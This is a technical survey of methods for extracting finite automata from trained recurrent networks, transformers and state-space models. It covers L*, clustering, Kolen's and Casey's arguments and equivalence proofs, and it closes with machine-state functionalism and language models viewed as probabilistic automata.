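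Testing random strings can easily miss rare disagreements, so Weiss and colleagues instead compare the proposed automaton with a rough map of the network. They divide the space of hidden states into cells and explore them by breadth-first search, as Omlin and Giles did. They also run the proposed automaton on the same strings and record which of its states goes with which cell. If the network and the automaton disagree about one of these strings, that string is a counterexample.

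The other possible conflict is that two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the proposed automaton. L* proposes only minimal automata, so some continuation must lead to different answers from those two states. Weiss and colleagues add this continuation to both strings and run the network on the results:

- If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, the automaton is wrong, and L* receives that string as a counterexample.
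- If the network agrees with the automaton on both, the network itself distinguishes the two histories. The cell is too coarse, so they split it and restart the search.

Suppose that L* has proposed the automaton that accepts only strings without 1s, and that the toy network's three values lie in separate cells. The empty string leads the network to the cell containing −0.8 and the automaton to its accepting state. The string 111 leads the network back to that cell but the automaton to its rejecting state. The empty continuation separates these two states, since one accepts and the other rejects. The network accepts 111 and the automaton rejects it, so L* can use 111 as a counterexample.

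The search begins with a single cell that covers the whole space. Weiss and colleagues split a cell by fitting a support-vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Each split adds one cell, however many units the network has. A split requires a concrete pair of strings, so the map stays small unless the network's behaviour is complicated.

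The map can also be too coarse to reveal an error. If 0.2 and 0.7 share a cell, the search on the toy network ends without a conflict and accepts the wrong automaton. To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues make the first split differently. They choose the 10 dimensions in which the two conflicting hidden states are furthest apart and cut each in half, giving up to 1,024 cells. They also give the search one accepted and one rejected string to check every time. Neither measure guarantees that the final automaton matches the network. The method does guarantee that every counterexample is genuine, so the automaton has only states that the network's behaviour requires.

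### What the extractions found

Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with a hidden size of 100 on each Tomita grammar. Their method recovered the correct automaton from each of the seven networks in less than 2 seconds.

They then trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on randomly generated regular languages with 5 or 10 states and alphabets of 3 or 5 symbols. They report that 36 of the 54 extractions ended with an automaton for exactly the target language. Their detailed results suggest that the 30-second time limit stopped 10 of these, since only 26 finished in time with an automaton of the right size. One LSTM extraction stopped too early, with a two-state automaton for a five-state target. Other runs reached the time limit with far too many states. One produced a 155-state automaton for a 10-state target, although this automaton still agreed with the network on nearly all strings.

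The method can also be applied to nonregular languages. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters and balanced parentheses, nested up to 11 deep. The first automata L* proposed were each correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample increased this depth by one, up to 8. An automaton needs a separate state for each number of open parentheses, so L* was in effect extracting a counter one value at a time.

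| Way of finding counterexamples | Greatest correct depth, GRU | Greatest correct depth, LSTM | Agreement with the GRU | Agreement with the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| partition of the hidden-state space | 8 | 8 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| random strings | 2 | 3 | 87.12% | 94.19% |

The agreement figures are for the training strings. Random sampling did badly because random strings are rarely balanced, let alone deeply nested. K-means clustering did no better. With up to 100 clusters, it only produced automata that were almost correct up to depth 3.

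The GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly, but near the end of the extraction, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. L* then began to learn the network's mistakes, so the next automaton no longer matched balanced parentheses to any nesting depth.

An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses showed the same problem more clearly. It had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but the search found in 1.6 seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and soon found "2hs.net" as well. After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The search found another counterexample, and L* was still revising its proposal when the 400-second limit expired. In the same time, random sampling found no counterexample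 beyond the string that Weiss and colleagues had supplied, and k-means gave an automaton that rejected everything.

A third network had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters. L* proposed the correct automaton for this language after 9.5 seconds, and the extraction would have looked perfect if the search had stopped there. A longer search found that the network also accepted "aca11", so the automaton did not match the network. When time ran out, L* had produced an automaton with 118 states that agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of the sampled strings.

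### Weighted automata

A language model outputs probabilities, so the extracted automaton must be weighted, with a number on each transition. In a deterministic weighted automaton, each string has only one path. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) notes that fixed-precision language models without intermediate reasoning steps can only be automata of this kind. Nondeterministic probabilistic automata can represent more distributions because many of them have no deterministic equivalent, whereas a nondeterministic finite automaton that only accepts or rejects always has one.

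Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extended L* to deterministic probabilistic automata in 2019, and Takamasa Okudono and colleagues published a version for general weighted automata in 2020. Two histories rarely lead to exactly the same probabilities, so a practical method has to treat rows of the table as equal if they are close enough. But one history can be close to two others that are not close to each other, so closeness does not divide histories into classes as equivalence does. The extracted automaton can therefore depend on the tolerance and on which histories the algorithm compares first.

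Natural-language vocabularies are too large for L*. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) returned to clustering. Their LSTMs sorted news titles into seven categories and Wikipedia comments into toxic and non-toxic. After every word, the researchers recorded the probability the network gave each category. They grouped these outputs into 40 clusters for news and 20 for comments, then counted the moves between clusters separately for each word. Dividing each count by the total for its starting cluster gave a matrix of transition probabilities for every word.

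Most of these matrices are nearly empty. The news data contain about 206,000 words, more than 20,000 of them distinct, and Wei and colleagues estimate that the median word appears only about twice. Such a word can supply data for at most about two of the 40 rows in its matrix. To fill an empty row, they average the moves from other clusters, giving more weight to clusters with similar outputs, and add a chance of staying in the same cluster. For example, suppose that a word has led from cluster 1 back to itself once and to cluster 2 three times, and from cluster 2 to each of them once. If cluster 3's row is empty and cluster 1 counts twice as much as cluster 2, the weighted counts for moves to clusters 1 and 2 are 3 and 7. With a 50% chance of staying in cluster 3, the new row is 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5.

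| How the automaton treats empty rows | Agreement with the network, news | Agreement with the network, comments |
|---|---|---|
| leaves them at zero | 26% | 57% |
| makes all moves equally likely | 60% | 86% |
| uses similar clusters | 80% | 91% |
| uses similar clusters, with two further adjustments | 84% | 94% |

One adjustment makes every word more likely to leave the state unchanged, so information from earlier words lasts longer. The other generates extra sentences by replacing words with synonyms or a placeholder.

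The agreement figures only compare the final category. The states are clusters of outputs, so they group histories by the network's current prediction, while a minimal automaton groups histories by how every possible continuation would be classified. For example, "the film was" and "the film was not" might lead to similar predictions, but adding "good" should have opposite effects. An automaton that puts both histories in the same state cannot reproduce this difference, even if it often reaches the right category.

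### Training networks to have discrete states

Extraction becomes easier if training already forces the network to use a small set of states. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, add k trainable vectors s₁ to s_k, called centroids, to an ordinary network. At each step the network first computes a proposed hidden state u in the usual way. It then gives each centroid a weight according to how well it matches u:

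αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the new hidden state is the weighted average of the centroids, α₁s₁ + … + α_k s_k. The temperature τ controls how much weight the best-matching centroid gets. As τ approaches 0, the hidden state approaches a single centroid and the network behaves like a deterministic finite automaton with k states. If the network instead picks one centroid at random according to the weights, it is a probabilistic finite automaton. Wang and colleagues prove both results for networks that carry only the hidden state from step to step, such as GRUs.

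They trained a GRU of this kind with 50 centroids on five of the Tomita grammars and extracted the transitions by counting. This gave the correct minimal automaton in every case, and the network used only as many centroids as necessary. They left out grammars 5 and 6 because an ordinary GRU had not learned them within an hour. The networks ran at τ = 1, where the proofs do not strictly apply, but the weights were concentrated on one centroid at a time, so the behaviour was nearly the same as in the case the proofs cover.

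The centroids do not restrict an LSTM's memory cell. On balanced parentheses, the best-performing regularized LSTM mostly used two hidden states, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and stored the nesting depth in its memory cell, much like a counter machine. It was trained on depths up to 5. On strings of at most 100 symbols with depths from 10 to 20, its error rate was 0.1%, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary LSTM.

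The restriction can reduce accuracy in networks without a memory cell. In one test, networks read the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time and had to identify the digit. The best regularized LSTM had an error rate of 0.8%, while the regularized GRU, which has no memory cell, had an error rate of 13.6%. Wang and colleagues note that the GRU had not converged after the same amount of training, so part of the gap may be due to slow learning. In another test, which involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best regularized LSTMs had error rates between 9.2% and 9.4%, compared with 10.1% without regularization.

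### State-space models and large language models

The networks from which Weiss and colleagues recovered exact automata were fairly large, with hidden sizes up to 500, but their languages had at most 10 states and five symbols. The complexity of the network's behaviour limits L*. The algorithm's table needs a row for every combination of state and symbol, so an automaton with 100 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 5 million rows, and the network has to process a string for each entry. The number of states is an even greater obstacle. If a model's predictions depend on exactly which two tokens came last, its minimal automaton needs a state for every pair of tokens, which is 2.5 billion for the same vocabulary.

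Some extraction methods do not need a list of every input symbol. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata whose inputs can come from an infinite set, such as vectors of sensor readings. They first compare their algorithm with earlier ones on the Tomita grammars, so their advance is more in the kind of input than in the complexity of the behaviour.

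Extraction from state-space models seems to have received little attention. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) does the reverse, using automata learning to set a state-space model's initial weights. For trained models, clustering their hidden states may be difficult. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found that the raw hidden states of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A classifier trained on these states did no better than always choosing the most common answer. The states may still differ in ways that matter to the model, but a clustering method would have to separate these differences from a large component that all the states share.

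The method of Weiss and colleagues needs only a vector to partition and a network that can answer membership queries. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) and *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore adapt it to transformers by using a chosen set of activations in place of the hidden state.

Recent work has obtained small automata for systems built on large language models by describing their behaviour much more coarsely. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses records of AI agents' actions to identify which steps directly follow one another, and builds an automaton from these transitions. The construction takes milliseconds, and the automata help predict an agent's next step and whether the agent will fail. They describe the agent's recorded behaviour, and their states need not correspond to anything in the hidden state or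 cache of the underlying model.

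## Which automaton a trained network is

### Four machines for one network

At least four machines, including an extracted automaton, could count as a trained network's automaton, and they can differ greatly in size. The table gives their sizes for the four-unit parity network built by Minsky's construction.

| Machine | What its states are | States for the parity network |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-pattern automaton | all patterns of bits that the hidden state can hold | 16 |
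| Reachable automaton | the patterns that some input string produces from the start state | 4 |
| Minimal automaton | classes of input histories that no continuation can tell apart | 2 |
| Extracted automaton | depends on the extraction method | depends on the extraction method |

The bit-pattern, reachable and minimal automata all accept the same strings. An extracted automaton may accept a different set of strings, and it is often much smaller than the reachable automaton.

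The bit-pattern automaton also determines what happens if a fault puts the network into a pattern it never reaches by itself. If all four units of the parity network are off, they stay off, and the network rejects whatever follows. If an Even unit and an Odd unit are on together, at least one of each is on after every later symbol, so the network accepts whatever follows. The 16 patterns lead to five different behaviours, only two of which occur without a fault.

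For a network with 3,200 bits of hidden state, only the size of the bit-pattern automaton is easy to calculate. Counting the reachable patterns requires following the network through them, and finding the minimal automaton also requires comparing everything that can follow each pattern.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1994), argued that extraction can produce a finite-state description of a network that has no finite-state organization. He objected to dividing the hidden states into regions, because vectors that lie close together can lead to different outputs later and so need not represent the same state.

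Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units that receives no input. It outputs A if its first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started 1,000 copies of it from points within 0.01 of a common centre. At first they all output A, and after one update they all output B. After 17 updates some output A and others B, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. An extraction method that puts the 1,000 starting points into one state would give that state several possible successors, although the network is deterministic.

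Smaller regions only delay the problem. In another of Kolen's examples, each update doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, which deletes the first binary digit after the point. Two numbers that share their first 20 binary digits can therefore be far apart after 20 updates. Regions a thousand times narrower delay this by only about ten updates.

Finite precision stops this. If the number is a fraction with k binary digits, each doubling shifts a 0 into the last place, so after k updates every starting value has become 0. More generally, two hidden states with the same bits can never separate. But regions that each contain only one bit pattern are the states of the bit-pattern automaton, which is far too large to extract. Kolen's objection therefore still applies to the coarser regions that extraction methods use.

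Kolen also argued that the observer's choice of regions can determine how complex a system appears. Suppose someone watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record consists of runs such as rⁿlⁿ or rⁿlⁿ⁺¹, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. The set of all such runs, for wheels of every speed, is context-free but not regular. If the observer adds a central region c, the runs have three nearly equal parts, and the set is not even context-free. Kolen concluded that whether a system is equivalent to a finite automaton depends on the researcher's bias.

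This conclusion is too strong for a trained recognizer. The wheel example combines the records of infinitely many wheels and leaves the observer free to decide what counts as an output. A recognizer has a fixed alphabet and a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting, which together determine its minimal automaton. The observer's choices still affect the extracted automaton. Extraction from the toy network that counts modulo 3 gave a wrong automaton using two intervals and the right one using four. Kolen accepted that this may not matter to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network.

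### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the minimal automaton. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* gives the result for networks that perform the computation robustly. Such a network has a region of hidden states for each state of the automaton, and from any point in that region it gives the same outputs as the automaton does from the corresponding state. The regions do not overlap, and each has a nonempty interior, so it contains more than isolated points.

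To see why robustness has this effect, suppose that noise can move the hidden state by up to ε after every update, and that the network still classifies every string correctly. After a string with an even number of 1s, noise could have moved the hidden state to any point within ε, and the network would have to answer correctly from there too. All of these points therefore belong to the region for Even. None can belong to the region for Odd, because the network must accept from one region and reject from the other if the string ends.

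Noise also limits the number of states. If the hidden state is one number between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.01, there is room for only about 100 such regions, so the minimal automaton has at most about 100 states.

Nearby hidden states in a robust network may still move apart, but this cannot change any later answer if they began in the same region. According to Blair and Pollack's *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995), Casey showed that the equal-interval extraction method of Giles's group finds the automaton of such a network once the intervals are narrow enough.

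The tanh version of the four-unit parity network is robust to noise. Without noise, the total input to each unit is −30, −10 or 10. Noise of up to 0.01 in each unit changes these totals by less than 0.5, so tanh still rounds to exactly −1 or 1, and the next update removes the noise. A state-space model that multiplies a single number by −1 each time it reads a 1 also computes parity perfectly without noise, but it is not robust because multiplying by −1 preserves the size of every error. If noise always pushed the number towards 0 by 0.01, it would reach 0 after 100 updates.

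Kolen considers continuous hidden states and regions that an observer draws without checking how the network behaves from each point, whereas Casey assumes that the network already performs a finite-state computation reliably despite noise. A digital network with deterministic arithmetic need not satisfy Casey's assumption. It could recognize a regular language exactly even if neighbouring bit patterns belonged to different states of the minimal automaton, and clustering would then fail.

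The same paper contains the faulty proof about noisy networks that Maass and Orponen corrected. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, Casey (1998) explained that the proof relied on a more general theorem than the one he had stated, and gave a corrected proof.

Training can make a network more robust. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports earlier work in which noise in the units' activation functions and suitable regularization made the units almost binary.

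### Networks that fit the data without becoming small automata

Blair and Pollack developed a test for whether ordinary training produces a small automaton. It avoids Kolen's complaint about regions because it groups hidden states by what the network does next. The test starts with two sets, the accepting and the rejecting hidden states. If a symbol takes some members of a set to one set and others to another, the test splits the set, and it repeats this until no set needs splitting. The final sets are the states of an automaton that matches the network exactly.

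A computer can run the test only on a finite grid of points, so the test always ends. Blair and Pollack therefore compared the automata it produced on two grids, one of 200 × 200 points and one of 500 × 500. The network probably recognizes a regular language if the automaton is the same size on both grids, and probably doesn't if the automaton is much larger on the finer one.

Each network had two tanh units and 17 adjustable parameters, and was trained on one of the seven short lists of examples that Masaru Tomita had published with his grammars. The table gives the sizes of the automata when the networks had learned all their training strings. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

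| Tomita grammar | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | still not regular after 10,000 epochs |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | still not regular after 10,000 epochs |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 states on both grids at 400 epochs |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 states on both grids at 600 epochs |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | still not regular after 10,000 epochs |

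On a real computer, every one of these networks is a finite automaton. The networks that Blair and Pollack call non-regular are then those whose minimal automaton seems to grow with the number of bits of precision. Such a network can fit all of its training data, so a perfect fit does not show that a network has become the small automaton its designers intended.

The network for grammar 4 changed from one kind to the other in a single epoch. After 371 epochs, the test gave an automaton with up to 2,564 states on the fine grid. The next epoch moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, and the test then gave the correct four-state automaton in three steps.

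A network can act as a small automaton even if its hidden states don't form visible clusters. The hidden states of the network for grammar 5 looked like scattered points, but the test on the fine grid found seven states. Blair and Pollack suggest that short lists of examples make it easy for a network to learn a non-regular language, and that fuller training data might prevent this.

### Training past perfect accuracy

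In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used much more data, training Elman networks with 100 hidden units on 100,000 strings of length 100 for each Tomita grammar. They trained each network to predict, after every symbol, whether the string so far belonged to the language. All the networks classified 1,000 strings of length 200 perfectly after one or two epochs, but training continued for about 20 more.

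Their extraction method runs the trained network on a few hundred short strings and builds a tree with a separate state for every beginning of a string. It then merges two states if they meet both of these conditions:

- The network accepts at both or rejects at both.
- The cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a tolerance, usually 0.01.

Merging creates loops in the tree, so the resulting automaton can process strings of any length. A final step reduces it to its minimal form.

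The tolerance can be justified for saturated networks, whose hidden values are all −1 or 1. With 100 units, two different hidden vectors have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 never merges them. Trained networks are only approximately saturated. On grammar 2, a tolerance of 0.5 merged too many states and gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string, while 0.01 gave a correct automaton with many unnecessary states.

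With 300 strings of length 10, the method found the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6 in all five trials, each with a different sample of strings. For grammar 7 it succeeded in three of the five trials, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters also succeeded on the first six grammars, but its accuracy on grammar 7 was only 57%.

Training past perfect accuracy made extraction easier. For grammar 6, Merrill and Tsilivis compared the same network after 2 and 20 epochs. It was perfectly accurate both times, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20 epochs. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall during training, though with some sudden rises. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that this happened because the weights kept growing, which brings a tanh network closer to saturation.

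### How hidden states merge during training

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe tracked how states merge during training. They trained a network of 100 ReLU units on the parity of every string of up to 10 symbols. After each epoch, they extracted an automaton by treating hidden vectors within a small distance ε of each other as the same state.

At first the automaton had few states and gave random answers. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorizing the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the transitions formed a finite automaton. At that point, the error on much longer strings also fell suddenly. The network remained correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times the training length.

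Their explanation is that the network's output changes smoothly with its hidden state. If two histories need the same answer and the network already gives it for one of them, moving the other's hidden vector closer also improves its answer. To make this exact, they model two nearby hidden vectors that gradient descent can move freely. The squared distance between them ends at

A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

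B is 0 only if the correct answers after the two histories agree for every continuation in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of these continuations. The vectors merge completely if B = 0 and A is negative, because the two parts of the formula then cancel. Histories that need different answers stay apart. For example, the squared distance is about 0.41 if A = −2 and B = 1.

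Two predictions of this model agreed with the experiments. All 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that merged had the same correct answers for every continuation, whereas about half would have disagreed if merging had nothing to do with parity. The model also predicts that merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights. When networks were trained with different combinations of the two, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from 50% to 100% at a boundary between combinations, although all the networks had fitted their training data. The networks with 50% accuracy were still trees, and those with 100% had become finite automata.

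A finite automaton can be correct on all strings even though training covered only short ones. Suppose every state of the extracted automaton is reachable with at most nine symbols, so that the training strings use every transition. If the automaton classifies all of these strings correctly, each state stands for one parity, and each transition keeps or changes the parity as it should. By induction, the automaton is correct on strings of every length.

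The paper claims that it is enough to train on all strings of length up to the number of states in the task's automaton, which is 2 for parity. This length is too short, because an automaton that accepts strings with no 1s or at least two 1s is correct on every string of up to two symbols but wrongly accepts 111. The training strings have to cover all the transitions of the learned automaton, which may be larger than the task's.

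The trained network's automaton had far more than two states, because histories too short to reach the threshold for merging kept their own states, as did some longer ones. Minimization reduced it to the usual two. Experiments with tanh units and with randomly generated automata gave similar results.

Both studies count groups of nearby vectors. Two vectors within ε of each other can still have different bits, so neither study shows that the number of reachable bit patterns falls. The induction therefore covers the network itself only if these small differences never grow enough to matter. The test on strings of 10,000 symbols is good evidence, but not proof, that they don't.

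### Can one prove that a network matches an automaton?

A search such as the one Weiss and colleagues used can find a disagreement between a network and an extracted automaton, but it cannot establish that there is none. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that equivalence between a ReLU language model with exact rational numbers and a probabilistic finite automaton is undecidable. No algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether the two give every string the same weight.

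The proof builds on Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation of Turing machines. While reading its input, a network can simulate a Turing machine and behave like a given automaton until that machine halts. The network and the automaton are then equivalent only if the machine never halts, so a general test for equivalence would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Even comparing a network with an automaton on a finite set of strings is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

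Comparing the network with the automaton is easier if the network's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that an algorithm can then approximate the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any string. It can list strings until the rest have a total probability below, say, 0.001 in both models. The two probabilities of any remaining string then differ by less than 0.001.

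This may take a very long time, because the approximation is NP-hard even on a finite set of strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that their proof extends easily to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits can represent one choice of values.

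At finite precision, exact comparison is always possible in principle. One runs the network and the automaton side by side and records each pair of states that they reach together. There are finitely many pairs, so the search ends, and the two machines are equivalent if they give the same answer in every pair. For the four-unit network and the two-state parity automaton, it finds only four pairs:

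| Pattern of the network | State of the automaton | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|
| Even-0 | Even | accept |
| Even-1 | Even | accept |
| Odd-0 | Odd | reject |
| Odd-1 | Odd | reject |

Following both symbols from each pair takes eight steps, and none leads to a new pair. This proves that the network computes parity for strings of every length. With 3,200 bits of hidden state, the same search could involve more than 10^963 pairs.

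A proof about whole regions could avoid listing the patterns. It would have to show, for each state and symbol, that every point in the state's region moves into the next state's region. In *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud studies a simpler certificate for Elman networks, a single region of accepting hidden states that the network never leaves once it enters. Such a region can exist only if the minimal automaton has an accepting state that no symbol leaves. The automaton for strings that contain 11 has one, but the automaton for parity does not, since a 1 always leads from Even to Odd. Bugaud's theorem does not rule out certificates with a separate region for each state.

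### A model of the behaviour or the network's own organization

An extracted automaton that agrees with the network on a sample of strings models the network's behaviour on such strings. Even proving that the two agree on every string would reveal little about the network's hidden states. A network that counts modulo 4 and accepts at 0 and 2 has the same minimal automaton as one that tracks only parity, although the first network's hidden states also distinguish 0 from 2 and 1 from 3.

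Researchers look for a mapping from hidden states to an automaton's states that preserves the transitions. *Automata in Space* (Llarena, 2024) reports such mappings for Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs with at most three hidden units that recognize parity and two even simpler languages. Any network that exactly recognizes a regular language has such a mapping, so the mapping's existence shows nothing beyond the network's correctness. This is because the hidden state determines the network's answers to all later inputs. Each reachable hidden state therefore corresponds to one class of histories, and hence to one state of the minimal automaton.

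The mapping is informative if a simple rule, such as a few regions with plain boundaries, describes it and predicts the network's transitions on strings not used in the extraction. A list that assigns each hidden vector to a state separately cannot make such predictions. The regions should also stay the same when the extraction uses a finer grid or a different tolerance, which would answer Kolen's objection that they reflect the observer's choices.

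Experiments that change the hidden state can provide stronger evidence if they put the network into hidden states that no string has produced, for example by adding noise or by averaging two vectors from the same region. If the region reflects how the network itself organizes its hidden states, the network should still follow the automaton's transitions. Replacing the hidden state after a string x with the one after a string y adds no information beyond running the network on y, because the network then continues exactly as it would have after y.

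The automaton that a trained network implements can depend on the size of the disturbance. The tanh version of the four-unit network follows the parity automaton despite small noise in every unit. But if a fault switches on a second unit, the network stops computing parity and never recovers.

By these standards, van Rossem and Saxe have a good case that their parity networks implement the automaton they extracted. They obtained it from the hidden vectors, which merged at the same time as the networks suddenly began to succeed on longer strings. Noise tests and a proof about regions would strengthen the case. The automaton that Wei and colleagues extracted from a news classifier is at best a model of the classifier's behaviour, because its states group histories only by the network's current prediction.

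## What machine-state functionalism requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in a system, not on what the system is made of. Machine-state functionalism uses a machine table to define this role. Block's *What is functionalism* introduces the idea with a version of the parity automaton that outputs "Odd" or "Even" after every symbol. The automaton's table alone defines its two states, so relays, nerve cells or a recurrent network could realize them.

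### Putnam's hypothesis

Hilary Putnam first compared minds with Turing machines in *Minds and machines* (1960). He argued that the puzzles of the mind–body problem are linguistic and logical and, as he later put it in *The mental life of some machines*, arise for any computing system of a certain richness and complexity. According to *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), the 1960 paper drew an analogy between mental states and the logical states of a Turing machine and explained how a machine could match the privacy of mental life.

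In a 1967 paper, reprinted in 1975 as *The nature of mental states*, Putnam went beyond analogy and proposed that pain is a functional state. He offered this as an empirical hypothesis, like the hypothesis that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, and not as an analysis of the word "pain". Its main rival was the hypothesis that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that view has to find one such state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses share whenever they are in pain, and another for every other mental state. If hunger has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, which Putnam thought overwhelmingly probable, the brain-state theory fails. A machine table does not specify materials, so very different animals can share one.

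Putnam's probabilistic automaton has a table that specifies, for every combination of a state and a complete set of sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and of each motor output. A deterministic machine is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Because one physical system can realize many automata, he defined three terms relative to a choice of table:

- A Description of a system is any true statement that the system has distinct states S₁ to Sₙ, related to one another and to its inputs and outputs by the probabilities in a given machine table.
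- The system's Functional Organization, relative to that Description, is the table.
- Its Total State, relative to that Description, is whichever of the states S₁ to Sₙ it is in at the time.

The hypothesis about pain then has four clauses:

1. All organisms that can feel pain are probabilistic automata.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind.
3. No such organism divides into parts that separately have Descriptions of that kind.
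4. For every Description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that an organism with that Description is in pain exactly when some of its inputs belong to the set.

Putnam called clause 1 empty because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. The hypothesis therefore depends mostly on clause 2, and he left the kind of Description it requires vague. He expected it to include something like a preference function and an ability to learn from experience, along with sensors that normally signal damage to the body. The inputs in clause 4 would rank very low on the preference function.

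Clause 4 ties pain to the organism's inputs and not directly to its Total State. Later philosophers usually discuss a simpler doctrine, which Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes as identifying mental states with total states of the machine. Block and Fodor (1972) give the most exact statement of it in *What Psychological States are Not*. In their version, every organism with a psychology has a unique best description, and each of its psychological states is identical with one state in that description's table. Their objections are to this doctrine, which is much stronger than the claim that organisms are automata.

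### Language models as probabilistic automata

A recurrent language model generates text by repeating three steps. The hidden state h determines a probability for each token, a program samples a token y from these probabilities, and the network reads y and moves to R(h, y). The probability of moving from h to a hidden state h′ is therefore the total probability of the tokens y for which R(h, y) = h′. This probability depends on h but not on how the network reached h. If the hidden state consists of D numbers stored in k bits each, there are at most 2^(kD) hidden states, so the model is a probabilistic finite automaton.

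Text from a user corresponds to Putnam's sensory inputs. If the arithmetic is deterministic, each token of that text moves the model from its current hidden state to the next with probability 1. A sampled token is an output and then becomes the next input.

The following two-state automaton generates only strings with an even number of 1s:

| State | Writes 0 | Writes 1 | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
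| Even | 0.5, stays in Even | 0.3, moves to Odd | 0.2 |
| Odd | 0.6, stays in Odd | 0.4, moves to Even | 0 |

The automaton generates the string 11 with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024. Although it chooses symbols randomly, theorists call it deterministic because the current state and the chosen symbol determine the next state.

Svete and Cotterell proved that Elman language models with threshold units define exactly the same probability distributions over strings as deterministic probabilistic finite automata. To turn a network into an automaton, they copy the network's next-symbol probabilities onto the transitions of its bit-pattern automaton. To turn an automaton into a network, they use Minsky's construction and store each state's next-symbol probabilities in the output matrix. They replace the usual softmax with sparsemax because softmax gives every symbol a positive probability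 in exact arithmetic and so cannot produce zeros such as the one in the table. The conversion from network to automaton works for any recurrent architecture at finite precision, but the reverse conversion fails for Mamba and other diagonal state-space models, which cannot implement every transition table.

A probabilistic automaton of the general kind may have several possible start states, and the same symbol may lead from one state to several others. Suppose an automaton starts in state X or state Y with probability 1/2 each and never changes state. In X it writes another a with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops. In Y it writes another a with probability 0.5 and otherwise stops. Someone who sees only the a's cannot tell which state it is in, but each further a makes X more likely:

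| a's so far | Probability of X | Probability of another a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.841 |

The last column keeps rising towards 0.9 without reaching it. A deterministic automaton is in one state after any number of a's, and each state has a fixed probability of another a. With N states it can produce at most N different probabilities, but this distribution needs infinitely many, so no deterministic automaton defines it.

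A recurrent model can define this distribution if it writes reasoning text that a program deletes afterwards. The model first writes "X" or "Y" with probability 1/2 each and reads this note back. It then continues with probability 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the note. After the program deletes the note, the remaining strings of a's have the right probabilities. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* generalizes this method by having the model write the automaton's current state next to every symbol, so that it can always read the state from its own text. The paper proves that fixed-precision Elman models with such text define exactly the distributions of probabilistic finite automata in general.

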